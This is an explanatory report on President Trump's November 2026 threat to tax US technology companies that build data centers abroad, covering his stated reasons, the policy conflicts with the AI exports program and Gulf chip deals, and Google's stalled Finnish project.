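# US Technology Companies' Foreign Data Centers and Trump's November 2026 Threat to Tax Them

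## What did Trump threaten on 20 November 2026?

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters at the White House that US companies that build data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax" and "tremendous penalties". He did not give a rate or start date or name a law he would use, and he said he had not yet told his own officials. The measures would mainly affect six companies: Google (owned by Alphabet), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI. All six run, rent or sponsor computing sites outside the United States, or plan to.

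A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. When someone streams a film or asks a chatbot a question, computers in a data center do the work, sometimes in another country. According to The Pulse of NH's *'Let Data Reign'*, a repost of an ABC News story, a site typically houses thousands of servers and needs a lot of land, cooling water and electricity, but employs few long-term workers for its size. An AI data center mainly contains chips for training AI models or for inference, the running of trained models to answer users.

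A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on a very large scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google use theirs partly for their own products and partly to rent out computing power to other businesses, which is called cloud computing. Oracle, long a seller of database software, now rents out computing power too. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds mostly for its own services. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies heavily on data centers that partners build and own, but it belongs in the same group because it uses so much computing power and sponsors such large projects.

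### The remarks

Trump opened the news conference by talking about data centers, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Trump Threatens a "Tremendous Tax" on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas*, an article for the investing site 24/7 Wall St. These were his first public remarks since a trip to Asia and a three-way meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping and Russian President Vladimir Putin. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio stood beside him.

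Trump said the United States was "not going to allow companies to build data centers" abroad, which, taken alone, is a ban. He immediately reversed himself: "If they do that, they can." But he threatened to tax those that did. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." When he turned to China, he also threatened penalties: "And we're going to put tremendous penalties on companies that try and do it" (Associated Press, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026).

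A ban, a tax and a penalty work differently. A ban forbids building. A tax makes building more expensive but leaves the decision to the company, so a sufficiently profitable project still goes ahead and the government collects the money. A penalty punishes someone for breaking a rule, but "they can" suggests that there would be no rule to break. Ehsan also counted three tools in the remarks and pointed out that each would follow its own legal path.

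News organizations interpreted the threat differently that afternoon. The Associated Press reported in the headline of its live updates that Trump would block the projects, and an Orlando radio station carried the updates as WDBO's *Trump says he'll block US companies from building data centers abroad* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) interpreted the threat as a tax, not a complete ban. Trump's wording somewhat favors the tax interpretation, since "they can" is the only phrase that addresses what happens if a company builds abroad anyway. But his only example suggests a ban, because he mentioned an unnamed company that wants to build in Finland and, as Mollman reported, said his administration would not allow the project to proceed. Google had announced a large Finnish investment in September, and Trump had already publicly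 objected to it, so he was evidently referring to Google.

Trump presented this as news to his own government, calling it "a breaking story" and saying, "I haven't even said that to my people." He added that he was telling them now and that many of them were in the room. Some officials may have been working on a similar idea without his mentioning it, but by his own account he made the announcement before discussing it with the people who would have to design the tax.

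### The reasons he gave

Trump first cited China, saying the United States could not let data centers go abroad because "China will take all of them". He did not explain what taking them would involve. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, saw a hint that he had AI facilities in mind, because Chinese technology firms have reportedly trained their models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia to get around US limits on exporting advanced chips to China. On 16 November, four days before the news conference, the Commerce Department had issued rules to restrict that kind of remote access. If this was Trump's concern, a tax on companies that build data centers would address it only indirectly, since the concern is about who rents the computers. Ehsan noted that Trump never explained how taxing American builders would keep computing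 capacity away from China.

His second reason was an analogy with semiconductors. He said earlier leaders "allowed that to happen with chips and everything else", that the result was "very destructive to our country", and that the United States began to fall behind then. But at the same news conference, according to *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* (2026), he said the country was ten years ahead of China in chipmaking and credited Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. The two statements are compatible if design is separated from manufacturing, since Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and relies on outside factories, chiefly in Taiwan, to make them. Trump did not draw that distinction. It matters for his analogy because a US company that builds a data center in Finland still owns and runs it, which is not much like handing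 production to a foreign manufacturer.

Both reasons rested on a view of AI as a race that one country wins. Trump calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He applied the same thinking to allies. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States would join a new AI program with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", and quoted Trump's explanation that "we're keeping it in this country". He was warmer about China than the threat would suggest, saying that he and Xi had agreed to work on joint guardrails for AI and that Xi had congratulated him on American progress.

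Trump's third reason was jobs and investment at home. "We want them to build it here," he said, adding that West Virginia would take companies that would not go to Texas or California. Most economists agree that the building boom helps the US economy, according to Associated Press updates carried by WDBO. But the gain is smaller than the spending suggests. UBS economists estimate that the largest technology firms will spend as much as $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, mostly on data centers. Much of that money leaves the country because the chips and much of the other material are imported. Goldman Sachs puts the contribution of AI investment to US growth in 2026 at 1 percentage point before imports and 0.2 points after them. So moving a site from Europe to West Virginia would bring construction wages, local tax revenue and some permanent jobs, but most of the value of the equipment would go to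 foreign suppliers in either case.

### The backlash at home

Trump was asking companies to build in a country whose voters had just turned against data centers. In *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, Bragg (2026) cited a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, showing that voters favored limiting development in 52 of the 53 data-center measures on ballots in 13 states through November 2026. Public anger over data centers and electricity bills also helped Democrats win control of Congress in the November midterm elections. In a CNBC survey reported by Inquisitr, 64% of registered voters opposed an AI data center within ten miles of their home and 13% favored one. States and cities have begun to impose moratoriums on new applications.

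Trump had defended the data center industry all summer. In August he acknowledged that data centers needed "a little public relations help", according to Fortune (2026), and by then he had persuaded large technology companies to sign a voluntary pledge to shield consumers from higher power bills. He said in an interview that communities that refuse a data center are "making a mistake", as covered in Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). At the end of August he argued that the sites would make communities "successful and rich", as ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) reported, and warned in writing that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers.

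On 20 November he repeated the argument and said communities should bargain with the developers: "Make them pay you," but "don't shut them off." He described two local deals without naming the projects. He said builders in Louisiana pay teachers $50,000 to get a project approved, and that somewhere else each resident gets $10,000. He also promised that the companies would lower local electricity prices by building their own power plants. That is true of some projects at most. When he made a similar claim in August, Axios pointed out that some developers are building plants that feed their sites directly, while others will draw on the public grid.

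On 19 November the Republican-led Senate passed a bipartisan bill that would speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects, and make data centers pay for the energy they use and the grid upgrades they need. Trump praised the bill and predicted "tremendous amounts of new building". It then went to the House. Faster permits for power lines do not oblige a town to approve a data center, however, and local refusals have also become a bottleneck. A company that took both the ballot results and Trump's threat seriously would expect sites to be harder to get in the United States and more expensive abroad.

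### What he left open

The following questions had no public answer when the first reports came out on 20 and 21 November. The answers to several of them would determine whether the threatened tax would affect a handful of new projects or most of the industry's foreign business.

- What is the rate, and what would it apply to? "Tremendous" is the only indication of size. Trump did not say whether the tax would fall on construction costs, on profits or on something else.
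- When would it start? He gave no date.
- On what legal basis? Congress holds the constitutional power to tax, and Bragg noted that Trump did not say whether he would go to Congress or rely on existing executive powers.
- Would existing sites be exempt? His verbs were "build" and "try", which point to new projects, but he promised nothing to the owners of data centers already in operation. Nor is it clear how he would treat an extension, or new chips in an old building.
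- Would the tax reach foreign subsidiaries, or only US parent companies?
- Does rented space count in the same way as an owned building? Companies often lease data-center space or computing power from another firm that owns the site. If leases were exempt, a company could keep its foreign capacity by letting somebody else build it. If they were not, the tax would also hit landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty, two US companies that rent out data-center space around the world. Their shares fell 4.89% and 6.63% on the day of the remarks, though technology stocks fell broadly and Ehsan thought it unclear how much the threat contributed.
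- Are only AI facilities meant? The Associated Press and others wrote of "artificial intelligence data centers", but the sentences they quoted from Trump refer to data centers without qualification.

Even a careful drafter would find that last question difficult. Deutscher gave the example of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, whose foreign data centers hold many graphics cards, the chips that do most AI work, but also run ordinary software for customers. Some of the buildings predate large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A definition based on the number of AI chips would need a threshold, and companies could arrange their equipment to stay below it. A definition based on use would require monitoring what the machines are doing, which changes by the hour. Without a definition, the tax would cover storing a European hospital's records as well as training a new model.

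### Official status

The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Ehsan reported. That evening it published its own account of the news conference, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), whose full headline mentions deal-making on healthcare but not data centers. According to Stan, the summary repeats the data-center remarks, but none of the releases that the White House put out that Friday sets out a policy. A press summary has no legal force, but this one shows that the president's staff were willing to reprint remarks that had surprised them a few hours earlier.

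As of 21 November, the threat consisted of spoken remarks and an official summary of them. Coverage from 20 and 21 November contains no executive order, bill, draft rule or instruction to an agency. This is firm evidence that no policy text existed by then, but it cannot show whether officials began to prepare one by early December 2026. If the plan needs a new tax law, Trump's party has little time to pass it before a Democratic majority takes over Congress in January. The Verge, as relayed by Inquisitr, expected that change to make the promise harder to keep.

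## Why do US companies build data centers abroad?

American companies could do only some of the work of their foreign data centers equally well in the United States. In a comment printed with Bragg's article on the threat, Ina Fried of Axios gave three reasons why companies with US data centers often need foreign ones too: reliability, low latency (a short delay between a request and its answer) and laws that require companies to process data in a particular country or region. Electricity shortages and slow permitting also push companies abroad, and host governments offer deals to attract them.

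The importance of each reason depends on what the data center is used for. During training, thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The chips usually have to be close together because they constantly exchange results. But no customer is waiting for them, and the company can copy the finished model's files to another continent, so a training site can go almost anywhere with enough power. Inference (running the trained model) and ordinary cloud services, such as payment systems or hospital records, serve customers directly, so the customer's location and the law that applies to the data matter more.

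### Distance and backup

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. Frankfurt is roughly 6,500 kilometers from the data centers of northern Virginia, so a request and its answer take at least 65 milliseconds. In practice they take about 90, because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. A data center in Frankfurt can answer a local user in a few milliseconds.

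Hardly anyone notices a single 90-millisecond delay, but business software often queries a database many times in sequence, and the delays add up. If a program in a Frankfurt office makes 20 queries in sequence, it spends 1.8 seconds waiting for responses from a data center in Virginia, compared with less than a tenth of a second for a local one. Much smaller delays impair online games and the control of factory machines. Delays matter least for text chatbots, which often take several seconds to finish a reply anyway. A US site could answer many European chatbot questions, so latency is a weaker reason to build an AI data center abroad than to build an ordinary cloud site.

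Cloud companies guard against fires, floods and power failures by keeping copies of customers' data in separate buildings and, for important systems, in a separate region. A second US region works well as a backup for an American customer, but less well for a German one. The safest way of copying makes the main site wait until the backup confirms each change, so a backup across the Atlantic adds 90 milliseconds to every payment or booking. Copying without waiting for confirmation avoids this delay but can lose the most recent changes when the main site fails. A country whose undersea cables have failed also can't reach a backup in Virginia.

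### Data residency

India has one of the clearest data residency rules. In April 2018 its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, directed payment companies to store full records of Indian payments only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of cross-border transactions. Companies may process a domestic payment abroad, but they must bring the data back and delete the foreign copy within a day. A US data center could therefore process domestic Indian payments but not store the records long term.

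Some European customers' cloud contracts require data to be stored in Europe, so a data center in the US cannot fulfill them. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, does not require companies to keep personal data in Europe, but it sets conditions for sending the data elsewhere.

Neither the Indian rule nor such a contract requires the American company to own the building, so the company could satisfy both by renting space from a local landlord.

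### Electricity, permits and host governments

Of the needs that lead companies to build abroad, electricity is the one a US site could most easily meet in principle, because a chip does the same work on Texan power as on Norwegian power. But getting that power soon is difficult, so companies often build training sites abroad mainly to save time. Bragg put the number of data centers operating in the United States in December 2025 at 4,000, with almost 3,000 more under construction or planned, and many of the new ones need grid connections in the same few years. IANS's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged at the same news conference that delays in getting permission to build at home could drive companies abroad.

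In deals with host governments, the location is part of what the government wants. A government may offer land, power, tax relief or its own business as a customer in return for machines on its soil and under its law, which a site in West Virginia can't provide. A tax would probably lead companies to move the projects they placed abroad for power. For projects tied to a residency rule or a government deal, they would probably either pay the tax or give up the customer.

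### US policy in favor of building abroad

The threat also conflicts with sixteen months of US policy. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on exporting American AI, and on 21 October the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a foreign buyer needs to run AI, from chips to finished applications.

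In its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the International Trade Administration includes data center storage and cloud services in the first layer of the AI package to be exported, and asks applicants to say who would build, own and operate what they sell. Applicants could request federal loans, equity investments or political risk insurance, so the government could in principle insure a foreign data center that it also taxes. A consortium, or team of companies, chosen for the government's list may get help from US diplomats and faster review of its export licenses, but it is not guaranteed a license, financing or a sale.

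The program started slowly. In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced that the department had received 78 applications by July, about three times what officials had expected. The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, four days before the threat, and now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). A second phase, in which companies can seek support for a single foreign deal without offering a full package, was due to open on 30 November.

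The Gulf agreements have grown since Trump's threat. In May 2025 he visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and announced large economic deals with all three. The United States had previously blocked major exports of AI chips to Gulf states for fear that they would reach China, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Later in 2025 it approved up to 35,000 chips each for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. On 23 November 2026, three days after Trump's news conference, the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that US companies operate in Qatar. The announcement does not mention a tax, and Dow Jones' 1 December report on the approval gave no sign that it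 had changed. Dow Jones also reported that Nvidia expects its partners to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030.

Trump spent the week before the threat promoting American AI to other governments. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026). Two days later Trump met the leaders of Australia, India and Japan, the other members of the Quad, in Manila. According to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026), he said the group was launching an AI accelerator, a joint development program, and spending more than $85 million to expand access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific. He also announced that the Philippines and Malaysia had promised to run their cloud systems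 on American technology, IANS reported.

By 20 November he was more guarded and wanted to join the Quad accelerator only "on a limited basis". IANS noted that he did not explain how the partners would divide the work or what research the US would share, and did not indicate that the tax would apply to the Philippine and Malaysian agreements.

Some of this is compatible with the threat. Trump may want to sell American chips to foreign buyers for their own data centers while keeping American companies' data centers at home. But that would not explain the 200,000 chips that US operators will run in Qatar. Either the tax would exempt such sites, or the Commerce Department has agreed to supply projects that the president wants to penalize.

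### "China will take all of them"

Trump named no American data center that China had taken, and his claim, read literally, has no evidence behind it. A related argument about control is more serious. If computing power decides who leads in AI, a large foreign site is a strategic asset under another government's law. The host government can inspect it, cut off its electricity or seize it in a crisis, and a friendly government may not stay friendly for the life of the building. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*, reports that Trump believes the most advanced AI must remain in American hands. Rainey also mentions the recent disclosure that Nvidia processors had ended up in China despite a law against selling them there, so the fear of leakage has some basis.

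Chinese companies can rent chips instead of seizing or smuggling them. They train models over the internet on machines in places like Malaysia, so the chips never enter China. Deutscher linked this practice to Trump's remark. The Commerce Department's November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), is meant to stop it.

This is the best-documented part of the China argument, but it is weak support for a tax on American builders. The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, but it exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The officials responsible for keeping chips from China evidently consider American operators safer than most others. If a tax drove American companies out of Malaysia, operators those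 officials trust less could end up with more of the country's capacity.

Washington can also attach conditions to the chips. The Commerce Department's Qatar deal requires controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities, and the bureau will monitor compliance. These conditions directly address rented computing, but they do less about the risk that a host government changes sides. That risk is the strongest reason to keep the most important training sites at home.

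Trump's comparison with chipmaking is harder to defend, because data centers build up less local industry than chip factories do. The best argument for it is that when chip factories moved to East Asia, suppliers and experienced engineers gathered around them, and governments have found it slow and expensive to bring such an industry back. But a data center employs few people, its owner replaces the chips every several years, and the most valuable knowledge is in chip design and software, which don't have to move with the building. A country that hosts many American data centers gains machines and some operating skill, but it doesn't learn how to make Nvidia chips by doing so.

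### If American companies stayed home

Before Trump's threat, some of his own officials argued that the United States stays ahead of China by being present in foreign markets. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in March that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies", according to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). In another Commerce Department release, he said he wanted the next generation of global AI infrastructure to use American technology and standards. David Fogel, also of the Commerce Department, called the competition with China "a race America has to win", as IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July. The administration also plans to name about a dozen AI companies "national champions",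 partly to help them expand overseas against Chinese rivals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*.

Their reasoning implies an objection to the tax, which is that if American companies leave a market, its customers will buy from Chinese or local suppliers instead. China is already making offers. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in September Xi promoted a China-led network for open-source AI among developing countries at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Customers who build their software around Chinese models and services may not switch back when an American company returns.

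If Trump is right that the US has a ten-year lead in chipmaking, Chinese suppliers cannot soon replace the American capacity that a tax would remove. But then it is hard to see how China could take all the data centers. A lead in chips also does not ensure that local companies will use American models, because they can download open-source Chinese models and run them on whatever chips they have, including American ones.

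A defender of the tax could answer that the United States can keep foreign markets by selling chips to local owners. The exports program leaves some room for this, since in exceptional cases a foreign company may be the main supplier of the hardware and cloud layer in a package for its own country. Nvidia might lose little, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google would lose cloud customers. Washington would also have to rely on foreign operators to enforce its rules on Chinese access, which the November rule treats as riskier.

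Still, not every foreign data center helps the United States compete with China. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They were criticizing the exports program, not defending a tax. But some foreign sites presumably displace no Chinese rival, so competition with China gives Washington little reason to favor them. In its call for proposals, the International Trade Administration similarly said that the case for support is generally stronger where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A flat tax would charge a company the same amount whether or not a Chinese supplier was also bidding.

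## Why did Google's Finland project become the example?

On 20 November, Trump pointed to only one project, Google's in Finland, which he had been complaining about for two months. Google announced it on 9 September 2026 as its largest single investment in Europe, and five days later Trump publicly asked the company to reconsider. The project suits his argument about jobs, because Google had just published large employment figures for it. It suits his other arguments less well. Finland is a NATO member and an unlikely place for China to take over a data center. When Trump said he would not allow the project to proceed, work at two of the sites had already stopped at the request of a Finnish regulator.

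### What Google announced

Google (2026) said it planned to invest at least €13 billion (about $15 billion) in Finland in 2027 and 2028, for data centers and supporting infrastructure in four places. Hamina, on the south coast, already has a Google data center, which opened in 2011 in a former paper mill. The other three, Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala, are farther north and would be new sites. The builder is Tuike Finland, a Google subsidiary that turns down all interview requests, according to the northern Finnish newspaper Kaleva (Huoviala, 2026).

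It is not quite clear what the €13 billion includes. The press release describes Google's clean energy projects as additional to that sum, but Koley (2026), in *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, a company blog post from the same day, includes energy projects and local partnerships in the total. Some of the money may therefore not be for construction, and a tax on construction costs might apply to only part of it.

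Google expects the work to support more than 37,000 jobs across Finland in 2027 and 2028, about 16,000 of them in construction. It expects the sites to support 7,000 jobs once they are running, including jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where employees spend their wages. Far fewer people will work at the data centers themselves. Around 400 people, including contractors, worked at Hamina in 2024, and a further expansion announced that year was to add 100 jobs, according to Business Finland's *Google announced an expansion of its Hamina data center*. That expansion brought Google's total investment in Finland to more than €4.5 billion.

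Google also forecasts that construction will add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finland's GDP. Over two years that is €7.2 billion, a little more than half of what the company plans to spend. Much of the rest will presumably go to imported chips and other equipment.

### The electricity

The energy contracts are unusually large for a data-center project. The most important is with Fortum, the Finnish utility that owns the Loviisa nuclear plant. Loviisa supplies about 10% of Finland's electricity and cannot run beyond 2030 without an expensive life-extension program, which could keep it running until 2050. Google agreed to a 22-year power purchase contract, which gives Fortum a predictable income and makes the program easier to justify. *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* (Frances and Vens, 2026) notes in a footnote that about €700 million of the necessary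 spending still awaited investment decisions. The contract was Google's first nuclear deal outside the United States, and Fortum's shares rose 15.5% on the news, according to a report carried by Euronext.

Google also signed contracts with two wind developers, bringing the new Finnish wind capacity it supports to 629 megawatts. A 94-megawatt battery near Kajaani is due to start operating in late 2027. It will store power for cold, windless periods, when Finnish electricity prices can jump.

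Google chose sites in northern Finland because the region produces more electricity than it uses and the sites are near strong points in the grid. A data center there can use power that would otherwise have to travel south, so the country needs fewer new power lines. Google worked with Fingrid, the national grid operator, and Business Finland, a state agency that helps foreign investors, to choose the locations.

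Frances and Vens cite a study, commissioned by Google, which found that putting one gigawatt of new demand in the Oulu–Kajaani region instead of the south could save Finnish consumers €520 million over 20 years. Because the study compares two Finnish locations rather than a Finnish data center with no data center, the €520 million does not measure the project's net benefit to Finnish households.

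### Did Google blame US permits?

Trump posted about the project on Truth Social on Monday 14 September. According to Kaleva's *Trump* (2026), a story by the Finnish news agency STT, he said Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland only because it found permits too difficult to get in the United States. He said he was not happy about this and wanted the company to change its thinking. Most of the long post praised the industry. ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) reported that he expected AI and data centers to drive the economy more powerfully than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet had. He also dismissed talk of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

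As far as the record shows, Google did not give that reason in public. Its press release and two blog posts of 9 September do not mention American permits. Koley attributed the investment to growing demand for services such as Search, Maps and Gemini, Google's AI model. The release adds that the sites will serve European people and businesses, and it praises Finland's clean power and available grid capacity. But a company would not use a press release written to please a host government to complain about conditions at home, and Google may have told the White House something different in private.

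Trump's explanation is also partly true. Google has lobbied for faster permits and grid connections in the United States, and many American sites lack the grid capacity it found in northern Finland. But the word "only" overstates the case. Google has been in Finland since 2009, it has European customers to serve, and it can't use power from a nuclear plant on the Gulf of Finland to run a data center in Texas.

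Google is not known to have replied publicly to the September post. The STT story mentions no reply, and the company did not withdraw or revise the plan in the following weeks.

In September, Trump said permits were the cause. If so, the natural remedy was to make American permits easier to get. In November he still acknowledged the permit problem, but he also threatened Google.

### How Finland responded

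Prime Minister Petteri Orpo responded the day after Trump's post. Suopanki (2026) reported for STT in *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* that Orpo was not "very worried". He said the investment benefited both countries, and he saw no possibility that Google would pull out, because it had large contracts and commitments tied to the project. He thought Trump's post was aimed at an American audience and meant to improve the investment climate in the United States.

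Orpo's argument about contracts is weaker than it sounds. A 22-year contract to buy nuclear power is a serious obligation, but Google already runs a large data center at Hamina that needs plenty of power, and nothing in the published terms obliges it to build another in Muhos. In its own release, Google refers to "plans to invest". Still, the contracts show that Google had gone well beyond a declaration of intent, and that leaving would cost it money even before any American tax.

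On the same day, President Alexander Stubb told the news agency AFP that Google's investments were good for relations between Finland and the United States, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle* (2026). He described Trump as headstrong and their relationship as pragmatic. He also credited Trump with getting NATO members to spend more on defense, which helps border countries like Finland.

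Twelve days later Stubb made his case in an interview with Fox, whose audience includes many Trump supporters. *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why* (Curto, 2026) reports that he attributed Google's choice to Finland's cybersecurity, clean energy and growing AI industry. He also argued that the country's resilience against hybrid threats, such as sabotage and cyberattacks, had become an advantage in attracting AI investment. That argument addresses a stronger objection than the one Trump raised, since Finland has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia and an American strategist could reasonably ask whether a large computing site is safe there. China is a less obvious danger, although TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, is also looking for Finnish sites because of the same electricity. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) puts the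 combined Finnish plans of Google, Microsoft and TikTok at more than $30.2 billion. If Google left, other companies, including a Chinese-owned one, could take its place on the grid.

The Finnish press immediately noticed that Trump had mentioned Finland again in his November remarks. Cedar News' *Trump uhkasi jättiveroilla niitä, jotka rakentavat datakeskuksia ulkomaille* (2026) relayed the tabloid Ilta-Sanomat's report. In the Swedish-speaking Åland islands, Ålandstidningen's *Trumps hot* (2026) reported that he demanded either a ban or an "enormous tax", the same ambiguity that had divided American newsrooms. Searches up to early December found no new statement from Orpo or Stubb. They may have made one that the searches missed, or seen no reason to answer a threat with no written proposal behind it.

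### The work that Finland stopped

Finland's rules have so far delayed the project more than anything Trump has done. Finnish law requires an environmental impact assessment for a project of this size, to identify its effects before they occur. The developer first submits a program that lists what it will study, then a report with the results, and the authority gives its conclusion.

Tuike Finland began this process for both northern sites in 2025. For Muhos, it planned nine data-center buildings on about 571 hectares but had not yet made a final investment decision, according to a statement by the regional authority, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus. For Kajaani, it planned eight buildings on 405 hectares, to be built either all at once or in stages, according to Luonnonvarakeskus' *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025).

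Google then started work too early. Helsingin Sanomat, Finland's largest newspaper, found that the company had tried to get an exemption for felling the forest at Muhos and later felled it without the assessment (Peltonen, 2026, in *HS*). The Guardian estimated that 250,000 trees were cut down. Fortune's *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) reported that contractors also stripped topsoil, built site roads and altered ditches.

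On 6 October the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority told Tuike Finland to stop preparatory work that significantly changes the environment at Muhos and Kajaani, immediately or no later than 23 October. Planning, measurements and soil surveys could continue. Google said the same afternoon that it would comply and that it had acted in good faith (Koskela, 2026, *LVV*). A week later the company reserved the right to do "stabilization work" with the authority's permission, and on 14 October it confirmed that it would resume preparation only after the assessments were complete.

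That will probably take months. Kallio (2026) estimated in *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli* that an assessment can easily take half a year, which would keep the sites idle through the winter. The authority also asked for a detailed water management plan for Muhos by 5 November. Rahko (2026) reported in *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen* that the authority gave Google more time that day because the plan was demanding to prepare. Searches found no later news about the sites and no sign that work had restarted by early December.

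| Site | Plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hamina | Expansion of an existing data center | Operating since 2011 |
| Muhos | Nine buildings on about 571 hectares | Forest felled and ground partly prepared; work suspended since October |
| Kajaani | Eight buildings on 405 hectares | Ground partly prepared; work suspended since October |
| Vaala | New site | Announced; no report of construction found |

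The two years of spending that Google announced had not begun, so most of the Finnish project would count as new if Trump's tax applies only to new buildings. It would also be a convenient time for Google to reconsider, because the northern sites are idle and the suspension gives it a reason to delay that is unrelated to US politics.

Local councilors in Muhos criticized Google's haste but still wanted the data center, and they thought residents had not turned against it, according to Kallio (2026), in *Muhoksen päättäjiltä ei heru Googlelle tyylipisteitä, mutta kunta haluaa yhä datakeskuksen*. National opinion is more divided. By late October, more than 96,000 people had signed a citizens' initiative for stricter control of data centers, including a fee to compensate society for environmental damage and resource use. Initiatives with 50,000 signatures go to parliament, so Google could face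 a Finnish charge on its data centers as well as an American one.

All this fits badly with Trump's explanation of the project. If Google went to Finland to escape slow permits, it has not escaped them.

### Google's other foreign commitments

Google has made at least one other foreign commitment as large as the one in Finland. In October 2025 it announced that it would spend about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030 on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. Its partners are AdaniConneX, a data-center joint venture of India's Adani Group, and the telecom company Airtel. The plan includes a gigawatt-scale data-center campus and a landing point for new undersea cables. Google has since broken ground there, according to a 2026 news item that appears alongside Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Invests 1 billion Euros in Finnish Data Center*.

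Google announced three large European investments in the autumn of 2025. It promised £5 billion over two years in the United Kingdom, where it opened a data center at Waltham Cross, north of London. That sum also covers research and engineering, including at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In Belgium it promised €5 billion for 2026 and 2027, mainly to expand its campus at Saint-Ghislain. In Germany it promised €5.5 billion from 2026 to 2029, including a new data center in Dietzenbach, near Frankfurt.

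*特朗普一句话搅乱硅谷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, listed Dietzenbach and Farciennes, a second Belgian location, as projects still moving forward on 21 November. It also listed established Google sites in Ireland, the Netherlands and Chile, and one under construction in Uruguay.

The sums are easier to compare per year, because the periods differ. The dollar figures below are approximate conversions.

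| Country | Amount and period | Average per year | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €13 billion, 2027–2028 | $7.5 billion | One site operating, two suspended, one announced |
| United Kingdom | £5 billion, two years from September 2025 | $3.4 billion | Waltham Cross open |
| India | $15 billion, 2026–2030 | $3 billion | Ground broken |
| Belgium | €5 billion, 2026–2027 | $2.9 billion | Saint-Ghislain operating; Farciennes in progress |
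| Germany | €5.5 billion, 2026–2029 | $1.6 billion | Dietzenbach in progress |

The announced totals for India and Finland are nearly the same, but Google plans to spend the Finnish money two and a half times as fast. The Finnish announcement was also the most recent of the five, and it came in the weeks before the midterm elections, when data centers were a political problem in the United States. That probably explains why Trump picked Finland. He never explained why a Finnish site bothered him more than an Indian one. The Finnish site should bother him less if the concern is leaving computing power under foreign control, because Finland is an ally bound to the United States by a defense treaty.

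### Finland in proportion

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $91.4 billion for 2025. Most of this money went to servers, and the rest went mainly to data-center buildings and network equipment. In February 2026, Alphabet told investors it expected to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion that year. It reportedly spent $51.4 billion in one recent quarter.

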